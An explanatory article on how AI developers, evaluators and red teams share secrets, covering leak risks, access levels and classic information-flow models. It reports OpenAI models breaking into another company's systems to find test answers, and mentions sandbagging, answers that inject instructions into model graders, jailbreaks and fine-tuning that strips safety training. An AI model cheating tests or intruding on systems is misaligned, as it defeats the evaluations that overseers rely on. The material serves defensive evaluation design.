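# Controlled exchange of sensitive information among AI evaluators, red teams and deployed systems

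## The parties, what each must protect, and what a leak does

Controlled exchange of sensitive information is the practice of passing secrets between organisations under rules enforced by contract, supervision or technical means. In artificial intelligence (AI), the need arises mostly from testing. The company that builds a large AI model knows more about it than anyone else and profits from its release, so governments, customers and the public want outsiders to examine it too. Those outsiders need material that the company guards, and they often bring secrets of their own. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), a policy text from the US government's telecommunications agency, lists documentation, data, code and models as the minimum that a comprehensive evaluation may require, subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security. Developers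 and evaluators still disagree about how to provide both the access and the protections.

Any such exchange crosses a trust boundary, the line between two parties or systems beyond which the sender no longer controls what the recipient does with the information.

### Who holds what

The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is the company that built the model and holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It also holds its training data, design choices, unreleased model versions and safeguard settings. It needs others to assess the model independently and to warn it of flaws early.

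An evaluator is an outside body, such as the nonprofit METR, that measures a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Evaluators' main assets are their private test questions and the code that scores the answers. They now need more from developers than they used to. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a statement by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a test of the final version shortly before release comes too late for risks that arise while the developer is using the model internally. It also argues that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

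A red team is a group of people, inside or outside the developer, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It produces working attacks, which seldom concern only one company. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several companies' AI systems at a conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways to get past the safeguards. The US government never published the resulting report, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

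Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models. They can draw on national-security knowledge that private evaluators lack, and they receive sensitive material in return. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their safeguard classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), along with details such as known vulnerabilities.

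The operator of a deployed system is the business or public body that runs a model inside a product. It holds its users' data, its instructions to the model and the connections to its other software. It needs to learn of flaws in time to act, but it may have no contract with whoever finds them.

### What a leak does, item by item

A leak of model weights does the most damage. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it and can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. The same applies to checkpoints, the versions that a developer saves during training, and to "helpful-only" variants, which never had the training that makes a model refuse harmful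 requests. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a variant to help with a cyberattack. Leaked news of an unreleased model does less damage but happens easily. In March 2026, a wrong default setting in Anthropic's content system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft announcements of its Mythos model (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026).

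Safeguard settings include the thresholds at which a filter blocks a request and the rules by which a model refuses. An attacker who obtains them can use them to bypass the safeguard. They also have commercial value, since a model with robust safeguards is easier to sell. An evaluator needs the same details to test whether a safeguard withstands attack.

A leak of private test questions or scoring code mainly harms the measurement. If test material enters a model's training data, which is called contamination, the test may measure memory instead of ability. This can happen by accident if a developer logs the questions and later trains on its logs. A developer who knows the questions can also tune the model to them, and may be tempted to tune it towards a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Knowing the test method may be enough, even without the questions. Bucknall and colleagues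 draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised the official test from inputs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout. The model itself may also seek out the answers. Doan and Anderson reported in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that OpenAI models under evaluation broke into another company's systems in July 2026 in search of test answers.

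Transcripts of what a tester asked and what the model answered combine several of these dangers in one file. They can contain the questions, the evaluator's technique, hazardous answers and the exact point at which a safeguard failed. Ordinary logs can also contain credentials. OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), an incident monitor entry, reports that researchers recovered passwords and access keys from publicly shared logs.

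A working attack can be used against any vulnerable system until someone repairs the weakness. After a leak, a developer can change a filter threshold and an operator can replace a password, but nobody can withdraw an accurate description of a dangerous biological or cyber procedure. Some test sets therefore need protection from the public as well as from the developer.

A leak of user data harms people who signed none of the agreements, and data protection law may forbid sharing the data. Developers withhold user data even when they share much else. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes six METR staff who have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

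Information can leak through people as well as files. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators who work on their premises could take proprietary knowledge to rivals, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an evaluator may also acquire legally relevant information, which can trigger reporting duties or expose its records to disclosure in court.

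### Why both sides need privacy

Bucknall and colleagues define this conflict precisely. Let Pₘ be the information that the model's owner M wants to keep from the evaluator E, and let Rₑ be the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Pₑ and Rₘ are the same two sets with the roles reversed. If Pₘ ∩ Rₑ is not empty, the evaluator needs something that the owner wants to hide, and there is a privacy problem. If Pₑ ∩ Rₘ is not empty either, the problem is mutual. "Information" here covers access to models and datasets, knowledge of what the other side is doing, and assurances. Their lists follow, though they do not expect them to apply in full to every evaluation.

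| Party | Wants to keep private | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights; architecture; training methods; training data; exact model version; sampling procedures (how the system picks its output); details of safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds; assurance that the evaluator's security is sound |
| Evaluator | Test datasets; methods and metrics | Exact model version; a version without safeguards; system datasets; probabilities of the model's next words; model internals; architecture and training details |

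Almost everything the evaluator needs is something the developer wants to keep private. The developer does not need the test questions themselves, but it does need assurance about the evaluator's conduct, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the test, which reveals the questions. A way to check the evaluator's conduct without seeing the questions would remove much of the conflict. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial of this kind between Anthropic and the UK institute, though it used a public model and public biology questions as stand-ins for the secret ones. Some conflicts may have simpler remedies. For instance, an arbitrary serial number could show that the tested and released versions are the same without disclosing anything else about them.

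Bucknall and colleagues also claim that existing arrangements protect evaluators less than developers. Evaluators mostly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a software connection that the developer hosts. The developer therefore keeps the weights on its own servers and receives every test question. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store requests, but in 2025 it was unclear whether that promise covered external evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark responded by keeping a "semi-private" question set for commercial models and holding back their fully private one.

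Later evidence from another part of the market supports the doubt about such promises. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore of the security firm Dragos sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing fake, traceable credentials. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that secrets resurfaced even where the zero-retention setting was on, so a privacy setting is weak evidence of what happens to a prompt. The failures involved hosting companies and resellers, and Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes that the study does not show that all providers leak. The study is also not evidence that the leading developers break their promises to evaluators.

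Bargaining power adds to the imbalance, because a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse the evaluation where it is voluntary. In 2025, most of the technical proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed also favored the developer, hiding the model from the evaluator while giving the developer a full view of the test. Bucknall and colleagues add that a badly drafted legal duty could reverse the imbalance and put the model's security at risk.

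There are two serious objections to evaluators keeping their tests secret. The first is that the public cannot judge the quality of a test it is not allowed to see. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, and that secrecy could vary with the sensitivity of the subject. The second is that developers know best how to test their own models. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. One reply is that a developer can share its knowledge of the model without seeing the test, though some work would be repeated. That seems right for knowledge that can be written down, but less convincing for skill that only shows once testing is under way.

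Outside evaluators have gained more access since these arguments appeared. Besides Anthropic's arrangement with METR, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. But wider access does not by itself hide an evaluator's questions from the developer, and evaluators who work on the developer's hardware, as METR's staff at Anthropic do, will find it hard to hide them.

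### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, each including the one before. The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe how much of a model's inner workings an evaluator can see beyond its outputs.

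| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Questions and outputs; checkpoints; helpful-only variants; reasoning traces; filters on or off | System prompt and tools; outline of training topics; safeguards and their performance; assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Adds fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, output probabilities and filter responses | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
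| AL3, white-box | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and the filters themselves | Adds a breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

Fine-tuning is further training on chosen data, and a loss function measures the error that training reduces. Activations are the intermediate values a model computes as it runs, and logits are its raw scores for each possible next piece of text. Gradients measure how a result would change with small changes inside the model.

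The label "black-box" can mislead, because an evaluator at AL1 sees no internals but may already be using a model without refusals and with the filters switched off. AL3 does not require the developer to hand over a copy of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which the evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly, without copying its parameters. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than even AL1 calls for. The three levels cover only what the evaluator receives and don't address what it can keep from the developer.

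### Permission to read and permission to use

An access level determines who may see what. Security engineers call this access control, which the US standards institute's glossary entry, NIST's *access control*, defines as granting or denying specific requests to obtain and use information or to enter facilities. Information-flow control consists of rules that still apply to information, and to anything derived from it, after access has been granted. NIST's security catalogue, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-4 Mappings*, describes it as regulating where information can travel, in contrast to who may access it.

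FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, shows why the difference matters. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI owns these problems and can read all the statements and all but 50 of the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most believed only Epoch would use their work. A later Epoch AI page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, still notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the set.

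OpenAI had permission to read the FrontierMath files and, according to Epoch's statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, had verbally agreed not to train a model on them. Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. In the same statement, Epoch calls the reserved set "unseen", but it has clarified that OpenAI receives the text of those 50 problems, which a developer could pay mathematicians to solve. None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but no technical barrier prevented it from training on the files, so outsiders had to trust its promise.

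Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) describe the general problem in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, observing that access checks restrict the release of information but not its spread. Access control alone protects a secret only if every program given access will keep it, and an access check cannot determine which programs will. Encryption has the same limit, because it protects a message in transit but gives no assurance about what the recipient does after decrypting it.

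### A running example

Each later step uses the following invented case. An evaluator has 1,000 private yes/no questions on hazardous biology. The answer key is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is less than a short paragraph of text. A model that guesses will get about 500 right. A developer has an unreleased model of 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, so the weights fill 700 gigabytes. The developer will not let the weights out of its control, and the evaluator will not let the developer read the questions. Both want a single score from the test, between 0 and 1,000, which takes less than ten bits to write down.

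Meanwhile, a red team testing the developer's model finds an attack that gets past its safeguards and also works on a rival's model, which is already in public use. The rival and the operators who run its model need to know about the attack, but each additional person who learns of it could misuse it or accidentally reveal it.

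## Labelling information and deciding who may receive it

In the running example, the developer's staff are allowed to know the weights and the evaluator's staff are allowed to know the questions, but nobody is allowed to know both. People can follow this arrangement using their judgement, but a computer needs a rule it can check every time a program opens, copies or sends a file. Computer scientists worked out the main rules between the 1970s and the 1990s, largely with armed forces and financial firms in mind. They designed most of these rules for settings with a single organisation in charge, which an exchange between a developer and an evaluator does not have.

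### Who sets the rules

Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who may open it. KAIST's *Secure Architecture Principles*, a set of lecture slides, contrasts this with mandatory access control, under which a central authority sets the policy and individual users cannot change it. Most office file shares are discretionary, so an evaluator's employee who owns the question file can give a contact at the developer access in a few seconds.

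Even a careful owner cannot control what a program does with a file after opening it, and the effects of granting access are hard to predict. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) cites a proof that there may be no general procedure for deciding whether the right to open a file will eventually leak to a given program.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs. For example, everyone with the role of biology tester may open the question file, and a tester who changes jobs loses that access. This makes staff changes easier to manage, but Metere (2026) rejects roles as the main safeguard in *enclawed*, a security design for AI assistants, because roles don't reflect how sensitive the data is. If a tester pastes ten questions into a new document, that document gets whatever permissions its folder has.

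Mandatory access control handles the pasted questions by labelling the data and applying central rules to the label, which neither users nor the owners of individual files can override. When two companies exchange data, someone first has to decide who the central authority is, since neither company would accept the other in that role.

### Levels, compartments and the join

A label consists of a level and a set of compartments. The level is a rank, for example from 0 for public to 3 for the most sensitive material. A compartment marks a project or subject that people may know about only if their work requires it. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) uses the same two parts, called classifications and needs-to-know, and treats access as a compromise if the person lacks either sufficient clearance or the need to know. So even the highest clearance does not entitle a person to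 read a file from someone else's compartment.

Write a label as (ℓ, C), where ℓ is the level and C is the set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments:

(ℓ₂, C₂) dominates (ℓ₁, C₁) if ℓ₁ ≤ ℓ₂ and C₁ ⊆ C₂.

Information may flow from a label only to labels that dominate it. Some labels are not comparable. For example, if D is the developer's compartment and E the evaluator's, neither (3, {D}) nor (3, {E}) dominates the other, so no information may flow between them. A simple ranking from public to secret could not represent this restriction.

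Denning's model also determines the label of anything that a program computes from several sources. The result gets the lowest label that dominates all of them, which is called the join:

(ℓ₁, C₁) ⊕ (ℓ₂, C₂) = (max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂), C₁ ∪ C₂).

In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A document that draws on medical and financial records may go only to places with permission for both.

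If a program may copy information from a to b and from b to c, the rules must also let it copy from a to c, because otherwise it could do in two steps what they forbid in one. With this and a few similar requirements, the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two elements have a least upper bound (the join) and a greatest lower bound. A sequence of operations is then secure if each operation is secure, so the computer can check them one at a time without predicting what the whole program will do.

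### Keeping weights and questions secret

The best-known rules for secrecy are those of the Bell-LaPadula model, whose rule on writing was added after Bell and LaPadula's first report. Each running program, or process, has a clearance, which is itself a label.

- A process may read a file only if its clearance dominates the file's label ("no read up").
- A process may write to a file only if the file's label dominates its clearance ("no write down").

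The reading rule alone would let a process with access to the questions copy them into a public file. Denning shows that the two rules together prevent this. If information passes from file a to file b through process p, then b dominates p and p dominates a, so b dominates a. Denning also found that the published description of ADEPT-50, an early time-sharing system without the writing rule, allowed a process with top secret clearance to write into an existing unclassified file.

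In the running example, suppose the weights have level 3 and the questions and answer key have level 2. The developer's staff have clearance (3, {D}) and the evaluator's staff have clearance (3, {E}). The program that runs the test needs clearance (3, {D, E}) because it has to read the weights, the questions and the answer key.

| Item | Label | How it gets the label | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
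| Weights | (3, {D}) | The developer assigns it | Developer's staff |
| Questions and answer key | (2, {E}) | The evaluator assigns it | Evaluator's staff |
| Transcript | (3, {D, E}) | Join of the weights and questions | Nobody |
| Score | (3, {D, E}) | Computed from the transcript and key | Nobody |
| Score after release | (1, no compartments) | Release rule | Staff of both |

The rules protect the transcript as both parties want, but they restrict the score just as tightly because they don't account for how much less a number reveals than the text behind it. Someone with clearance for both compartments could read the score, but could also read the weights and the questions, which is what the parties set out to prevent.

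They therefore need declassification, an authorised decision to release information that its label would otherwise hold back. In this case, a small program could have an exemption from the writing rule and use it only under these conditions:

1. Both parties have signed an approval that names the model version, the question set and the scoring program.
2. The value is a whole number from 0 to 1,000.
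3. The program has not already released a score for the same model and question set.

The second condition stops anyone from sending out a piece of the transcript in place of the score. The third limits what someone can learn by repeating the test. Neither party would want this program to run on the other's machine, so it makes sense to run it in an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the operator cannot read.

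### Keeping results honest

The secrecy rules let a process write to a file it cannot read if the file's label is higher. This gap matters in testing because a developer's employee with clearance (3, {D}) could overwrite the results file at (3, {D, E}) without seeing its contents.

Kenneth Biba's integrity model, also from the 1970s, covers this case. Its labels rank information by how reliable it is, and its rules reverse those for secrecy. A process may not read data of lower integrity than its own ("no read down") or write to data of higher integrity ("no write up"). As Metere notes, Biba's rules don't prevent disclosure, so a system that needs both secrecy and integrity must keep separate labels for each.

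In the running example, the answer key, the scoring program and the results would have high integrity. The developer's staff and the model under test would have low integrity, so they could not change the key or the results. The model is included because models sometimes target the test itself, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

Biba's rules, applied strictly, prevent the scoring program from reading the answers it has to score, because the program has high integrity and the model's answers have low integrity. The usual solution is a checking step that admits low-integrity data only in a fixed, harmless form. This is easy for yes/no questions, since the checker can accept only the words "yes" and "no". Free-text answers are much harder to check. If a second language model grades them, an answer can contain instructions meant to influence the grade, and no simple check of the format will catch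 them all.

### Staff who serve rival developers

An evaluator may have several developers as clients. Each wants to be sure that testers who have seen its secrets will not use them while working for a competitor. Banks and consultancies have the same problem, and *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned their solution into a formal rule.

The rule groups each client's files into a company dataset, and the datasets of competing clients into a conflict-of-interest class. Staff may open any company's files unless they have already opened those of another company in the same class. A tester who has worked on OpenAI's files could later open a hospital's files but not Anthropic's. The system therefore has to record which companies' files each person has opened.

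Brewer and Nash prove that the organisation needs at least as many people as there are companies in its largest conflict class. An evaluator with five competing developers as clients needs at least five testers, and may need more, because if all five have opened files from the same developer, none of them can work for the other four. The original rule also has no time limit. If METR applied it to the six staff who have employee-level access at Anthropic, none of them could ever do similar work at OpenAI. That would severely restrict a small organisation, so a time limit may be a sensible compromise, although testers will not forget what they learned when the limit expires.

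A second rule covers indirect leaks. Suppose one tester works for OpenAI and a hospital, while another works for Anthropic and the same hospital. The first could copy OpenAI's secrets into the hospital's files, where the second would find them. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid people to write to one company's files if they can read another company's unsanitised files. As a result, a tester who has opened the files of two clients may not write to either client's files. Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) point out this loss of write access and find that what the original paper means by write access can be interpreted in several ways. An evaluator who adopted the rule would have to decide where such a tester's reports should go.

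Information may circulate freely if it has been sanitised so that nobody can tell which company it concerns. Brewer and Nash warn that this works only if there is enough data to prevent readers from inferring the source. With only a handful of leading AI developers, readers could often guess the source. The attack in the running example is an even harder case, because the rival developer cannot fix the weakness without learning how the attack works. The rule would stop the red team from sharing the attack with the rival as long as it counted as the first developer's confidential data.

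The rule applies to people, not the programs they use, because otherwise a tester could open two competitors' files by using a different program for each. Brewer and Nash also argue that Bell and LaPadula's labels cannot express the whole policy. If one analyst falls ill and another stands in, the labels do not show which files the replacement has already opened. Sandhu later revisited how to enforce the policy with a lattice in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (1992).

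### Labels with more than one owner

The release rule for the score requires approval from both parties, but under a classic mandatory system someone still has to administer the labels. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) removes the need for a central authority to approve releases. Each label names the information's owners and lists the readers each owner permits. Only people on every owner's list may read the data. When a program combines two pieces of information, the new label includes the owners of both, and an owner who appears in both original labels permits only the readers on both of its lists.

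Let D now stand for the developer and E for the evaluator. The weights have the label {D: D}, which means D owns them and permits only D to read them. The questions have the label {E: E}. The score depends on both the weights and the questions, so it gets the label {D: D; E: E}. No reader is on both owners' lists, so nobody may read the score, as before.

Each owner can add readers to its own list but cannot touch the other's.

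| Who relaxes its restriction | Label on the score | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | {D: D; E: E} | Nobody |
| Developer only | {D: D, E; E: E} | Evaluator |
| Evaluator only | {D: D; E: E, D} | Developer |
| Both | {D: D, E; E: E, D} | Both |

Each party can let the other see the score but cannot gain access to it alone. Publication requires both to lift their restrictions. Whoever relaxes its restriction first lets the other see the score with no guarantee of the same in return. A program that acts for both can avoid this problem by making the two changes together. In Myers and Liskov's bank example, a small program acts with the authority of both the bank and the customer. They suggest that it could be a certified industry-standard product, or part of an audit facility outside the bank's control.

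The method also works for more than two parties. If a government institute contributes 100 of the 1,000 questions, it becomes a third owner of the score, and the evaluator cannot waive the institute's restriction. The evaluator could run the other 900 questions separately to get a score that the institute does not restrict.

A program in this model may also process information that the person running it has no right to read, because the label limits where the results can go. This suits a test in which no human should see the weights and questions together. But the approach requires a computer that both sides trust to enforce the labels and a reliable way of verifying identities, and Myers and Liskov assume both.

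In one example, a medical study, researchers analyse patients' records and then publish the results by removing their own restriction. Myers and Liskov consider this acceptable if the study has so many patients that nobody can extract information about any one of them. The label system establishes who may approve a release, but it does not check this condition, so the owners have to work out what the release would reveal.

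### How much a score gives away

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a stricter standard in 1982 under the name of noninterference. A system satisfies it if changes to secret inputs make no difference to anything that an outsider can observe. For a program with a public input p and a secret input s, the condition is:

output(p, s) = output(p, s′) for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′.

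In the running example, the weights and the questions are both secret. Noninterference would require the same score for every possible model and every possible set of questions. If one model scores 620 and another scores 480, the score depends on the weights, and the test violates noninterference. Any useful score will reveal something about the secrets, so the parties have to agree on how much it may reveal.

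Noninterference is still useful for a test's outputs other than the score, such as progress messages, error codes and log files, none of which needs to depend on secrets. Dorothy and Peter Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a check built into the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions. The check can prove that supposedly nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential inputs. The parties could require such a proof for every output except the score.

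The number of possible outputs limits how much a release can reveal. A pass or fail result reveals at most one bit. A score from 0 to 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it reveals at most log₂ 1,001, or just under 10 bits. Separate scores for five topics with 200 questions each reveal up to about 38 bits. A list showing whether the model got each question right reveals up to 1,000 bits, as much as the answer key contains. Anyone with that list and the model's answers could reconstruct the key, because every question has only two possible answers.

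These limits measure the amount of information disclosed, not the harm it could cause. One bit is enough to reveal that an unreleased model has passed a threshold for helping to make biological weapons, and that bit may matter more to the developer than the other 999 bits.

### Objections to labels

A long-standing complaint is that labels only ever rise. Denning describes systems that never lower a file's label, even after someone has replaced the contents with something harmless. If a program on the evaluator's server read one transcript in such a system, everything it wrote afterwards would carry D and E, including the staff rota. Staff who cannot do their work will ask for exemptions or move to a computer without labels. The remedy is to start a fresh process for each evaluation and to lower labels only under specific rules. *The Bell–La Padula Model* (1985), a guide to the model's later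 form, lists rules for changing the level of a file or a process. The remedy works well for evaluations with a clear beginning and end, but less well for a research group that reuses the same data for years.

Information can also leak without any program copying it. Suppose a test program deletes a public file only if the answer to the first question is "yes". Anyone who sees that the file is still there after the program runs knows that the answer is "no", even though the program did nothing in that case. Denning calls this an implicit flow, and checking the program's code before it runs can catch it. Checking while it runs is riskier, because a program could deliberately break the rules in a pattern that encodes a secret, which someone could then read from the log of blocked operations.

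These models do not cover some other channels. Denning leaves out signals such as a program's effect on the computer's load, and Myers and Liskov leave out timing. A developer who hosts the test might learn something about the questions from how long the AI model takes to answer each one. Labels cannot prevent this leak, but it can be reduced with fixed response times and isolated hardware.

Mislabelled data is probably the more common danger, since a system enforces wrong labels just as it enforces right ones. A similar mistake, a wrong default setting, exposed Anthropic's internal documents in March 2026. The standard remedy is to give new files a restrictive label until someone lowers it. Metere makes a related argument that unsafe software defaults risk accidents at every upgrade and installation.

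Correcting a label afterwards does not recall copies that have already left the system. Denning adds that the change can itself convey information, because a user who can no longer see a file learns that something about it has changed. Two items that are harmless separately can also be sensitive together. Denning's example is a list of names and a list of salaries, where the pairs of names and salaries need a separate rule. In AI testing, the code name of an unreleased model and an anonymous score may each be harmless but together reveal what the developer is about to release.

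Labels offer little protection if the person who can declassify the information is careless or under pressure. Myers and Liskov limit the damage by letting each owner release only its own part, and auditors can concentrate on the few places in a program where releases happen. But one manager with the right authority within the evaluator's organisation could still release every question. Requiring two signatures would help against carelessness, but it would help less if the developer had made its continued cooperation conditional on the release.

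Labels work only on computers that enforce them, which is the most serious limitation for exchanges between companies. A labelled file on another company's ordinary laptop has no more protection than a paper document stamped "confidential". Bell and LaPadula addressed only what happens inside the computer, which they described as only part of a total system. A tester who reads a question on a screen can still remember it.

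If Epoch had kept ownership of the FrontierMath problems and labelled them for OpenAI to read but not pass on, any model OpenAI trained on them would have inherited that restriction. OpenAI would then have needed Epoch's approval to release the model. This would have required enforcement on both sides, with OpenAI running its training on computers that enforced Epoch's labels.

### Attempts to use labels in AI systems

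Labels have a mixed record outside the military. Myers and Liskov acknowledge in a later article, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, that information-flow control "has been difficult to put into practice". Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a guide to systems with several security levels, notes that the defence community demanded far more computer security than businesses needed. An evaluator that holds dangerous biology questions may have security needs closer to the military's than to those of an ordinary business.

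Two single-author projects from 2026 apply the classic models to AI, though neither is designed for exchanges between a developer and an evaluator. Metere's enclawed adds labels to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and uses Bell and LaPadula's rules to control what the assistant may read and write. A third part of each label restricts who may receive the information, and organisations can choose their own levels or use presets for sectors such as healthcare and finance. Metere reports a suite of 356 tests, 95 of them simulated attacks, but states that the project is not an accredited security certification. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) attaches sensitivity labels to data that an AI agent reads, so that a separate program can detect attempts to send that data elsewhere.

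## Choosing how much access to the model an evaluator gets

Labels determine who may read a file, but an evaluator also has to run the model. A developer can allow this in many ways, from only sending questions and receiving answers to a full view of the internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the choice rests with the developer. A developer who starts from what it is comfortable sharing may not give the evaluator enough access to test the claim in question. It is better to state the claim first, find the least access that can test it, list the threats that this access creates, and only then choose controls.

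### From the claim to the access

"The model is safe in biology" is too vague to test. It could mean that the product refuses hazardous questions, that the model lacks the knowledge to answer them, or that it would still lack that knowledge after a thief had retrained it. An evaluator can test the first claim using only outputs, with the safeguards on. Testing the second requires a helpful-only version with the filters off, because the evaluator could otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Testing the third requires fine-tuning the model.

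*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) matches testing techniques to levels of access, and Charnock and colleagues do the same for tests of dangerous capabilities. The table draws on both.

| Question | Least access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the product refuse harmful requests? | Outputs, with all safeguards on |
| What can the model do without safeguards? | Outputs and reasoning traces from a helpful-only version, filters off |
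| Has a small change made the model more capable? How likely is a rare answer? | Log-probabilities |
| Could someone who retrains the model restore a suppressed ability? | Fine-tuning |
| Does the filter withstand attack without help from the model's own refusals? | Filter responses, or the filter by itself |
| Does the model hide an ability, or a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off (a backdoor)? | Activations and gradients |
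| Do the developer's own tests support its public claims? | Internal reports and transcripts |

Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, can greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose the model in the running example has a 0.6 chance of answering each of the 1,000 questions correctly. Its expected score is 600, but the score of a single run varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15.5 questions. Averaging k runs reduces the standard deviation to 15.5/√k, so the evaluator needs about 240 runs, or 240,000 queries, to reduce it to one question. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 0.6 directly and needs only one query per question. This works if the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the probability depends on the reasoning it produced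 in that run, and the evaluator has to go back to repeated runs.

The same probabilities help an evaluator measure rare behaviour. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's pieces gives the probability of the whole answer, so the evaluator can calculate that a particular dangerous answer would appear once in a million attempts without running them all.

Fine-tuning access matters because safety training can suppress knowledge without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. Testing with fine-tuning is most relevant when customers can fine-tune the model or the weights might leak. A developer that sells no fine-tuning service and guards the weights well can reasonably question whether such testing is needed.

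Access to a model's internals helps most when the evaluator wants evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. An evaluator who sees only outputs can hold many conversations and report seeing no difference in how the model treated conservatives and liberals. An evaluator who sees activations can train a small program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics and so cannot pander to them. This is stronger evidence than the conversations provide, although the program may simply have been too weak, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

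To answer some questions, an evaluator needs documents rather than deeper access to the model. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The attestation revealed almost no confidential information, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

### Is black-box access enough?

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the voluntary outside audits known to the public had given evaluators little beyond outputs and summary documents. Their main argument against such limited access is that an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, and the choice of inputs affects the result. A run without failures therefore proves little about whether the model has weaknesses. Gradients make the search for failures much more efficient because they show which changes to an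 input would bring the model closer to failing. Searching with gradients also finds attacks that look like gibberish and that no human tester would think to try.

Outputs also don't show the cause of a failure. An evaluator whose request is denied may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it, and the model's own explanation of its behaviour is often wrong.

One of their examples slightly weakens the case for white-box access. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the gradients of an open model, then tried them on the closed one. An evaluator can therefore get part of the benefit of white-box access without asking for it. But if an attack fails to transfer, one built on the closed model itself might still succeed.

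*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box tests. It treats access to outputs as the minimum for an informative audit. It also points out that outputs show how the system will behave in practice, that black-box testing suits any kind of model, and that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper does not settle when a test needs more than outputs.

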